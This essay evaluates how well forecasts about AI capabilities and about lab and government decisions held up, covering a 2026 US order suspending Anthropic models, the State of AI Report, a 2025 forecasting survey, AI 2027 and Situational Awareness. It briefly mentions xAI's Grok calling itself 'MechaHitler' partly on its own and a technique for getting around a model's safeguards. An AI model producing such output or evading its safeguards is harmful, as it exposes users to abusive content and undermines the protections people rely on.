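Think tanks publish many forecasts of government policy, usually without probabilities. *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of eight people at the Atlantic Council in January. The Council on Foreign Relations also asked six of its fellows for their views.

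Forecasters' safest predictions held up. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council expected governments to agree on scientific assessments and voluntary principles while avoiding binding limits on high-risk uses, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations called large binding agreements on AI unlikely in 2026. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the US government opposed a binding one on AI, so base rates and incentives both made an agreement unlikely.

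The predictions about chips are harder to grade. Tess deBlanc-Knowles expected the United States to "double down" on exporting its AI technology, starting from the H200 decision. Chris McGuire expected bipartisan pressure to reverse that decision to intensify. Both could easily be right at once, and neither forecaster specified how large a change would confirm the prediction. McGuire also estimated that the exports could add two to three years' worth of growth to China's computing power in 2026 alone, but that depends on how many chips Beijing allows in.

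Horowitz thought American chips were more likely to help Chinese companies compete at the frontier than to weaken China's motive to invest in its own chips. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored three points below the best closed model on one index. That result fits his view but doesn't settle the question, since Moonshot might have done as well with the chips it already had.

None of the 14 contributors predicted the year's most surprising American export control, which the US government imposed on an American company's models. McGuire came closest, writing that the administration would have to decide whether to seek a global framework to stop the spread of certain extremely advanced AI capabilities. Governments would have negotiated that framework with each other, whereas the actual measure was an order to a single company.

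### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

In a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panel members who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model that spring, which suggested to them that models had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also considered Article 93 of the EU's AI Act the earliest plausible trigger, because it would let the Commission restrict a model's availability from August 2026.

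The United States acted first. Early in June, Trump signed an executive order letting developers voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

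Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and is meant for work such as cyber defence. The government seems to have worried about a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that an unnamed source at the company told Reuters the software flaws found with this technique were already known and had been patched.

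The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the restriction on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

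Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Forecasters can watch for these conditions, as they can with the clauses in which labs say when they may weaken their own promises, although "circumstances" could mean almost anything.

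None of this settled the panel's question, because Anthropic had already released both models and the question was about restrictions on an initial release. The same order might have counted if it had come shortly before the launch, though the organisers would still have had to decide whether a measure justified by national security was a restriction "on safety grounds". At a constant rate, the panel's forecast of 25% by 2028 implies a chance of about 1% at most for such a restriction in the first three weeks.

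RAND's question about export controls on frontier models, which ran until 31 July 2026, did not cover the order either, because it excluded measures against a single company. Two groups had asked whether governments would restrict frontier models, but when a government publicly did so, neither question covered it. Question writers have to guess the legal form of a government's action as well as its substance, and an executive can choose from many forms.

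OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to judge. On the same Friday that Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI said that it had delayed GPT-5.6's full public launch at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. The request affected an initial release, but it was not an order. OpenAI could in principle have refused, though it had good reason to agree after seeing its rival lose access to its own best products. The institute said it would watch the case to see whether it met the criteria.

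The administration's incentives explain the end of the episode better than its beginning. It wanted the world to use American AI, so it had little reason to keep two leading American models off the market for long. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute might have suggested more trouble to come, but it could equally have led to a lawsuit, a lost contract or nothing at all, and it doesn't explain the request to OpenAI.

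How predictable such an episode looks depends on the question asked. The order was in force for 18 days, or about 5% of 2026 up to early December. A forecast made in January that the US government would not be blocking foreigners from an American model on a particular day that year would nearly always have been right, but a forecast that it would not do so at any time that year would have been wrong.

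The second question was the important one for a hospital that relied on Fable 5 to check its software for flaws. The hospital would have lost the model overnight and could not have known that it would be back in less than three weeks. Mythos 5 came back sooner, but only for approved organisations. The newest OpenAI model was also available only to vetted partners, so the hospital would have needed an older model that it already knew how to use.

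## Forecasters graded on both kinds of question

Most people who forecast benchmark scores did not also forecast export controls or AI laws, so a difference in accuracy between the two kinds of question could come from the forecasters instead of the questions. Suppose a strong forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.15 on conduct questions and 0.20 on technical milestones, while a weak one has 0.25 and 0.30. Conduct questions are easier for both. But if only the weak forecaster answers the conduct questions and only the strong one answers the milestone questions, milestones look easier, with a score of 0.20 compared with 0.25 for conduct.

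Comparing each forecaster's results on the two kinds of question avoids this problem. The comparison is even fairer if every forecast has the same starting date and deadline. But it can't correct for expertise. People who publish forecasts of both kinds mostly work in AI or invest in it, so they may do better on technology than an equally careful person with a different background.

Four sets of forecasts allow some version of this comparison: the yearly predictions in the State of AI Report, the 2025 survey of 421 people, the scenario *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Only the survey includes probabilities for yes-or-no questions, and it has just four such questions.

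### Technology and governments in the State of AI Report

Nathan Benaich's team ends each annual State of AI Report with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, then grades them a year later as hits, partials or misses. By the 2026 edition, the team had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

The predictions came without probabilities, so it is hard to know whether 57% is good. Benaich's team argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of the predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. But one correct prediction, of "limited progress" on global AI governance beyond voluntary commitments, was close to a forecast of no change.

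In July 2026, the team sorted the 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 reports by topic. The table leaves out two topics with one prediction each.

| Topic | Score with half credit | Hits | Partials | Misses | Total graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Biology | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Media | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
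| Research | 63% | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Hardware | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Geopolitics | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Investment | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Benaich's team concluded that it predicted technology and the companies that build it better than it predicted dealmakers and governments. This doesn't mean that capabilities are easier to forecast than conduct. The highest-scoring category, industry, covers adoption, products and company behaviour, so much of it is conduct. Policy also scored slightly higher than research, so the main evidence that governments are hard to predict is the geopolitics score.

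Geopolitics contains only four predictions, and the State of AI Report's full list shows that most of them are not about government decisions. One was that a lab in China would make a significant research breakthrough. Another was that Chinese and European defence start-ups would raise more than $100 million. A third was that a foreign state would invest at least $10 billion in a large American lab and set off a national security review. The fourth was that a government in the OECD group of mostly rich countries would block the purchase of a leading machine learning company, and it was the only one that depended mainly on a government.

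Adding policy to geopolitics gives a larger sample. Together they earned 5.5 points from 10 predictions, or 55%, while research earned 10 from 16, or 62.5%. The standard error of the gap depends on how much the individual grades vary (s²) and how many there are (n):

standard error = √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂) = √(0.192 ÷ 10 + 0.217 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.18

A rough 95% interval for the gap is 7.5 ± 35 percentage points, or 1.96 standard errors either side. Research could be anywhere from 43 points easier to 28 points harder to predict than government policy. If the gap stayed the same, narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would take about 280 predictions of each kind. At ten predictions a year in total, collecting them would take more than 50 years.

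Which category scores higher depends on how partly correct forecasts are counted. If they count as misses, research leads policy and geopolitics by 56% to 40%. If they count as full hits, policy and geopolitics lead by 70% to 69%.

Benaich's team also graded some of its full hits generously. In 2021 it predicted that small models would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. The team counted this as a hit, although Google's MaxViT scored 89.53%, below the record of 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters. Regrading the prediction as a miss would lower the score for research predictions to 56% and remove nearly all of the gap.

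Sorting the predictions by what they are about has the opposite effect. The Chinese research breakthrough moves to research, and the 2018 prediction that Asian chipmakers would be drawn into the trade war, which Benaich's team filed under hardware, moves to governments. A prediction that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training one model moves out of research, because it is about a company's spending. Research then scores 11 points from 16 predictions and governments 4.5 from 10, which triples the gap to 24 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap still runs from −11 to 58.

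The grades given in 2026 are also inconclusive. Under the original labels, they bring the totals to 7.5 points out of 14 for policy and geopolitics and 11.5 out of 18 for research. One of the new half points went to a prediction that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. According to the State of AI Report, the team graded it before the November vote, when only the first part could be checked.

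Benaich's team's explanation of its misses is more useful than the percentages. The team was often right about the direction but too early, on government policy as well as technology. It also sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company. In 2024, for example, it predicted that Apple's research would speed up the development of personal AI that runs on a phone or laptop. Apple shipped such features, but its research did not drive the trend. A forecast about the technology alone would have avoided that mistake.

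### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern in one survey

The 2025 survey is a better test because hundreds of people answered the same questions over the same seven weeks, with the same deadline. The respondents were unrepresentative of forecasters in general. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all respondents expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030.

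Five questions were about benchmarks, including RE-Bench, which measures performance on open-ended machine learning research. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong reference solution. Another question was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue times 12), and another was about the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

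The last column divides the actual change by the change the median respondent expected. A figure of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a higher figure means the change was larger than expected.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
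| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Public concern | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

On this measure, respondents made their largest errors on the two questions about AI's effects on the world. They underestimated revenue and overestimated worry.

Respondents could also add an 80% interval, which should contain the true value 80% of the time. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals did, compared with 65% for revenue and public concern together. This is the clearest sign in any of the four records that the same people were better at forecasting technology. But everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so the hundreds of intervals amount to only seven tests. Respondents also didn't do better on every benchmark, since 70% of intervals contained the Cybench result and 73%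 contained the result on public concern.

The excellent FrontierMath forecast also involved some luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% too high. Pooling the two groups produced a nearly exact forecast.

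Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, and applying that to the correct starting figure gives $21.8 billion, which removes about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold. Many respondents had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, a method that worked well for them on benchmarks but made their revenue forecasts too low.

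Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same kind of error. She overestimated most of the benchmarks but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. The pattern changed in her forecasts for 2026. Her time-horizon forecast, described earlier, soon looked too low. She also expected the three companies to reach $110 billion in annualised revenue by December, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion in July. One person's results in one year are a poor guide to which kind of question she will find harder the next year.

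None of these seven questions is about what a lab or a government will decide. Revenue depends on the choices of millions of customers as well as on how good the models are, and public concern is an opinion. The survey's hybrid questions about the risk levels OpenAI would report came closest to being about a lab's conduct.

### Misjudging what labs would report

OpenAI's framework at the time rated each model from low to critical on four risks, before any safeguards. The survey asked whether the ratings would rise by the end of 2025:

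| Risk | Rise | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

The average over the three settled questions is 0.26, about what answering 50% every time would score. Without the CBRN question, which Binksmith and colleagues at first expected to leave unsettled, the average is 0.14. The other two questions settled quickly. OpenAI had reported medium cybersecurity risk for its Deep Research system and medium autonomy for o3-mini before it replaced the framework in April.

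Some respondents thought OpenAI would avoid reporting a high CBRN risk because doing so would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this a small part of the error, since the same reasoning should have lowered the forecasts for the other risks too. The larger part came from misjudging capability. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to help an expert invent a truly new threat, and they were probably right. But a model could also be rated "High" for giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and they underestimated how soon one would do so.

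Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, which asked the same question, at one point showed a 10% chance, further from the eventual ruling of "Yes" than the survey's 30%. A 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 if the answer is "Yes". But OpenAI no longer used the category named in the question, so some forecasters may have expected dangerous models and still doubted that the wording would allow a "Yes".

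Views about disclosure hurt forecast accuracy more on Cybench. Many respondents who explained their forecasts thought labs would rather not publish a high score on a hacking benchmark because it would suggest dangerous abilities. But Anthropic published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran. The question therefore resolved at 82%, 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

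The respondents used the labs' incentives to answer a technical question, and this made their forecast worse. They noticed that labs want to avoid scrutiny but gave too little weight to other incentives. Labs also want to show customers that their models are good at security work, and a lab that has promised to test for dangerous abilities looks worse if it says nothing. Someone who ignored the labs' motives and extended the trend might have done better.

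Disclosure does not explain the whole error. After the result was known, Epoch AI inferred from a few dozen of the respondents' written comments that some people had not extrapolated. The starting figure was again out of date. The survey listed the best Cybench score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the survey's rulings and chose its scoring method. According to the AI Futures Project, he kept his own entry anonymous for that reason. The project's three named entrants were strong on more than one kind of question. Compared with other respondents, they did especially well on Cybench and public concern, and worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

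### How fast events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a dated scenario, so its authors grade it by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace it predicted. If progress expected in 12 months took 24, the pace is 50%. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

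The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Individual results varied much more. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

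Forecasters who grade their own work have a lot of discretion, as the grade for time horizons shows. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclose both figures. Readers in April 2025 had only the graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the published forecast.

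*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, revised the overall grade in the summer, putting the pace at roughly 70–90%. Kokotajlo uses 75% in his own forecast. Part of the improvement may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very slow SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The largest remaining error was about public concern, as it was for many people in the survey.

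Pace is a poor measure of what governments and labs do. A benchmark score can be 75% of the way to its predicted value, but a percentage like that has no clear meaning for a decision a government has not made. In the scenario's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring computing power. Lifland and his co-authors say this does not seem to have happened. The miss does not lower the 70–90% figure, because the prediction was qualitative. They also left out a numerical prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing budget, for lack of data.

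The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well, and so did much of what the scenario predicted about companies. For example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, but most people did not adopt them. Some of the successes were easy, and Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that a passage on how labs write rules for their models' behaviour was already true when they published it. Others are debatable, such as the prediction that deployed models would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own, and the prediction's wording leaves it unclear how to grade such a mixed case. The scenario also overestimated the gap between labs.

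It would also be unfair to treat the scenario as its writers' best guess, because they said it was faster than their median expectations. Lifland's own median for human-level AI was around 2031. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore a larger error for someone who took the scenario as a forecast than for the people who wrote it.

### Five months ahead after all

In November 2026 the same group concluded that real progress was ahead of the scenario on the measure it cares about most, how much AI speeds up AI research. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with AI accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later.

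In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92. The group had lengthened its timelines during 2025 as the early grades came in, so on this measure the original story did better than the revised model.

The estimate is uncertain, since applying the same 80% share to METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 times gives AI's contribution as anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5 times. The estimate also covers one company, while the grades of 65% and 75% cover many measures. In August, AI's contribution to research was among the slowest of those measures. It went from well behind to five months ahead in under three months, mainly because of one new report. Outsiders can see so little of this work that new evidence may change the grade more than progress in the technology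 does.

Using what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI, Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He finds that the task lengths implied by *AI 2027* at 80% reliability are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Both assessments could be right, because AI can speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, even if it usually fails at long ones. A grader could therefore find the scenario too slow on the speed of research and far too fast on unsupervised work.

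Whether a lab will announce that it has reached such a point is a separate question. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress to double from its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. The company said in its stock market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Someone who judged the technology correctly could still have been wrong about what Anthropic would declare that week.

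### An outside count of 53 predictions

Someone independent of the *AI 2027* team has split the scenario into 53 predictions and tracks each one against public evidence. In a 2026 count, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track, 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable.

The tracker's headline figure is that 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding those that nobody could test yet raises this to 61%. Also excluding the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%, because only four predictions were plainly behind. Any success rate taken from this table therefore depends on how "emerging" predictions are counted.

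According to the tracker's creator, predictions about safety, security and government tend to come true on time or early, while capabilities lag. The best example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI did something similar. The Pentagon's involvement with AI labs also seemed early.

Finding software flaws is a capability, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that conduct is easier to forecast. The remaining pattern is that AI got better at hacking sooner than expected and improved more slowly than expected on some other tests. When a reader objected that capabilities were broadly on time, the creator agreed about several headline benchmarks and narrowed the claim to a few cases, including SWE-bench, the size of training runs and the effect of AI on research. METR's November report has since weakened the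 claim about research.

An independent grader removes one source of bias but can introduce others. The creator started the project because the scenario seemed convincing and other people were dismissing it. AI agents gather the evidence and draft the changes, which the creator approves. Every verdict has its own page with evidence on both sides, so a sceptic can at least check it.

### Aschenbrenner's essay after two years

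*Situational Awareness* came out in June 2024, and outsiders have graded it several times. A scorecard from mid-2026 covers eight of its main predictions. The middle column shows whether each is a technical milestone, conduct or a hybrid.

| Prediction | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at much knowledge work by 2025–26 | Milestone | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Milestone | On track |
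| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | Conduct | On track or ahead |
| Open models fade | Hybrid | Wrong |
| Models can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Milestone | Open |
| The US government starts a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027–28 | Conduct | Open |
| AI research accelerates explosively in 2027–29 | Milestone | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Hybrid | Too early |

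Only four predictions have been properly graded, and three of them did well. The predictions about AI milestones did as well as the one graded prediction about what labs or governments would do. The forecast about open models failed. It depended on both how fast methods would spread and what companies would publish.

A forecast graded "on track" can also be off by a sizeable amount. An earlier audit found the growth in effective compute "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) above or below the line. At tenfold growth a year, an error that size equals six months of progress, which is small for a ten-year forecast but large for a claim about 2027.

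Grading too early can produce the opposite mistake. A March 2026 scorecard listed revenue as the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate was then $60 billion. One reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, particularly with months still to go. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion, which would make the forecast correct if it was worded to cover the industry, but not if it was about a single company.

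The mid-2026 scorecard handles vague wording better than most. Its author grades each prediction by what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it to mean, rather than by the reading that is easiest to defend afterwards, and says in advance what would change each verdict. For instance, the author would reopen the failed prediction about open models if those models fell more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row. Both the author and the March evaluator disclosed that they relied heavily on Claude to gather and assess the evidence.

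China is the hardest part to grade, although much of the essay's argument depends on it. Aschenbrenner expected an intense race between the United States and China. The March scorecard covered this so briefly that a reader complained, and its author added a section. That reader saw no sign of a race, arguing that Chinese labs were mostly copying American models and that China had not produced a competitive chip. Another reader thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, which counts somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour. But this reader saw little state support for a huge build-up and noted that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200. The two disagreed partly because Aschenbrenner never specified what would count as a race. One of his main warnings was about the theft of model weights and research secrets. Even if he was right, there would be little evidence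 of it, because successful spies keep their work secret.

The prediction of a government project is clearer and may be the better test. Investment in AI was already rising steeply when Aschenbrenner wrote, so he could get that forecast right by extending a trend, much as he did with computing power. A national project would break with existing policy, and he predicted it from incentives, arguing that no government would leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. The US government has since ordered one lab to suspend access to its models and asked another to delay a launch, but it has left building the models to companies. The prediction has until 2028 to come true.

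## Forecasting conduct and capability together

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a national AI project depends on his predictions about the technology. People who hold the third view, that nobody can forecast either capabilities or decisions without forecasting the other, think most important questions about AI involve this kind of dependence.

### How capabilities and decisions affect each other

Capability trends continue only if people keep paying for them. METR says the pace of investment needed to maintain the current rate of progress may be unsustainable. Each year that the trend holds, investors and company boards have decided to spend much more than the year before. Release decisions also affect the trend, because a lab that withholds a model earns no revenue from selling it and has less to spend on the next one.

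New capabilities also prompt decisions. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the faster progress since about the summer as one of two reasons he had become convinced that labs must slow down. OpenAI similarly said, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

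Faster progress can therefore speed up later progress by bringing in revenue, or slow it down by worrying people. A trend fitted to past data includes the effect of revenue, because labs have been reinvesting it for years, but very little of the effect of worry, because the clearest slowdowns came only in 2026.

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a probability of disaster means little unless the forecaster states which choices she assumes.

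A published forecast can change what labs and governments do. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and the group behind it now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. A government that takes such a scenario seriously may act to prevent it, which would make the forecast look wrong.

Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points of published probability lead to precautions that lower the chance by 5 points. If f is the published forecast, the chance of disaster becomes:

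p = 0.6 − 0.5f

If an event has a 60% chance without a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by half a point, a forecaster who publishes 60% lowers the chance to 30% and will probably look like an alarmist. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 40%, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A lab that reads that its rival will soon automate AI research may hurry to do so first. Nobody has measured how strongly AI forecasts affect decisions, so forecasters can't yet calculate how much to adjust for these effects.

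### Scenarios written one period at a time

A scenario writer can include these effects by letting each decision follow from the capabilities that exist at the time. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and later added a branch with a more hopeful ending in which AI development slows down.

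Kokotajlo had written a simpler scenario alone in August 2021. It correctly included AI models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American export controls on AI chips, which began 14 months later. This suggests one person can foresee both technical progress and a government's response to it. But Kokotajlo and colleagues chose which successes to mention, and they say the scenario also got many things wrong.

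Critics object that every detail adds an assumption. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). With 20 steps the chance is 12%. Readers may not notice this, because a detailed story with clear causes is easier to imagine than a bare outcome. People sometimes even judge an event and its cause together to be more likely than the event alone, which cannot be true. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

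The objection is correct about whole scenarios, and Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of it. They call their scenario "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, not their median. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, even though human-level AI probably won't arrive that year.

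The objection matters less if readers treat a scenario as a source of questions. They can give each event its own probability and grade it separately, as outsiders have done with *AI 2027*. If an event fails to happen, they should also lower the probability of the later events it would have led to. The scenario still helps readers find connections that a list of separate forecasts could miss, such as how a government might respond to the theft of a model.

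### Wargames with labs and governments

In a wargame, different people make the decisions, so no single writer controls the story. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and reported on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die.

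No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI in the game because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game, and many players already knew about AI safety. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan mainly to get its chip factories.

A forecaster who used these games to predict how labs behave in general would not have expected Anthropic to delay its training run in November 2026. But the players faced a harder choice, because they were deciding whether to deploy an AI that might give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, while Anthropic was risking part of a short lead. The delay therefore doesn't show that the games are a poor guide to the end of the race. Labs may be willing to slow down for weeks now but unwilling to do so when they think the winner will gain a decisive advantage.

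The frequencies in these games aren't probabilities either. The facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They kept records of only 17 of the 43 games. Players mostly came from groups already interested in AI strategy and risk. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be, partly to make players consider that possibility, and later found that the faster pace was closer to reality.

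There is still good evidence that acting out a conflict predicts decisions better than just thinking about it. In the *Role Thinking* experiments, 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates tried to predict decisions in nine conflicts by imagining each party's point of view. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of students acted out the same conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. The researchers could check these results because they knew how the conflicts had turned out, but nobody can yet check a game about superintelligence that way.

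### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The experts were also asked how safeguards would change the risk, which separates the effect of a model's capabilities from the effect of people's responses to them.

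In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to study the effects of faster AI research. They surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period ending before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
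|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The extreme events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. Most of the disagreement about acceleration disappeared once both groups assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, and nearly all of the change was in the superforecasters' estimates. But when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, they still disagreed strongly about the extreme events. Both raised their estimates by similar proportions. If estimates of 18% and 0.5% both double, the gap between them grows from 17.5 to 35 percentage points.

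The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events, while the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived and would cause massive change. So evidence about capabilities could settle much of their disagreement about the speed of research, but not about how the world would respond. METR considers the results only suggestive, because so few people took part and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

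How leaders respond to an event can even reverse its effect on a forecast. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how various events would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems had, for example, frozen the assets of a large group of people for over a year. A reader objected that such a shock might lower the risk by making leaders take the danger seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another study, people who were worried about AI did lower their estimates when they imagined AI causing a series of deadly or destructive incidents.

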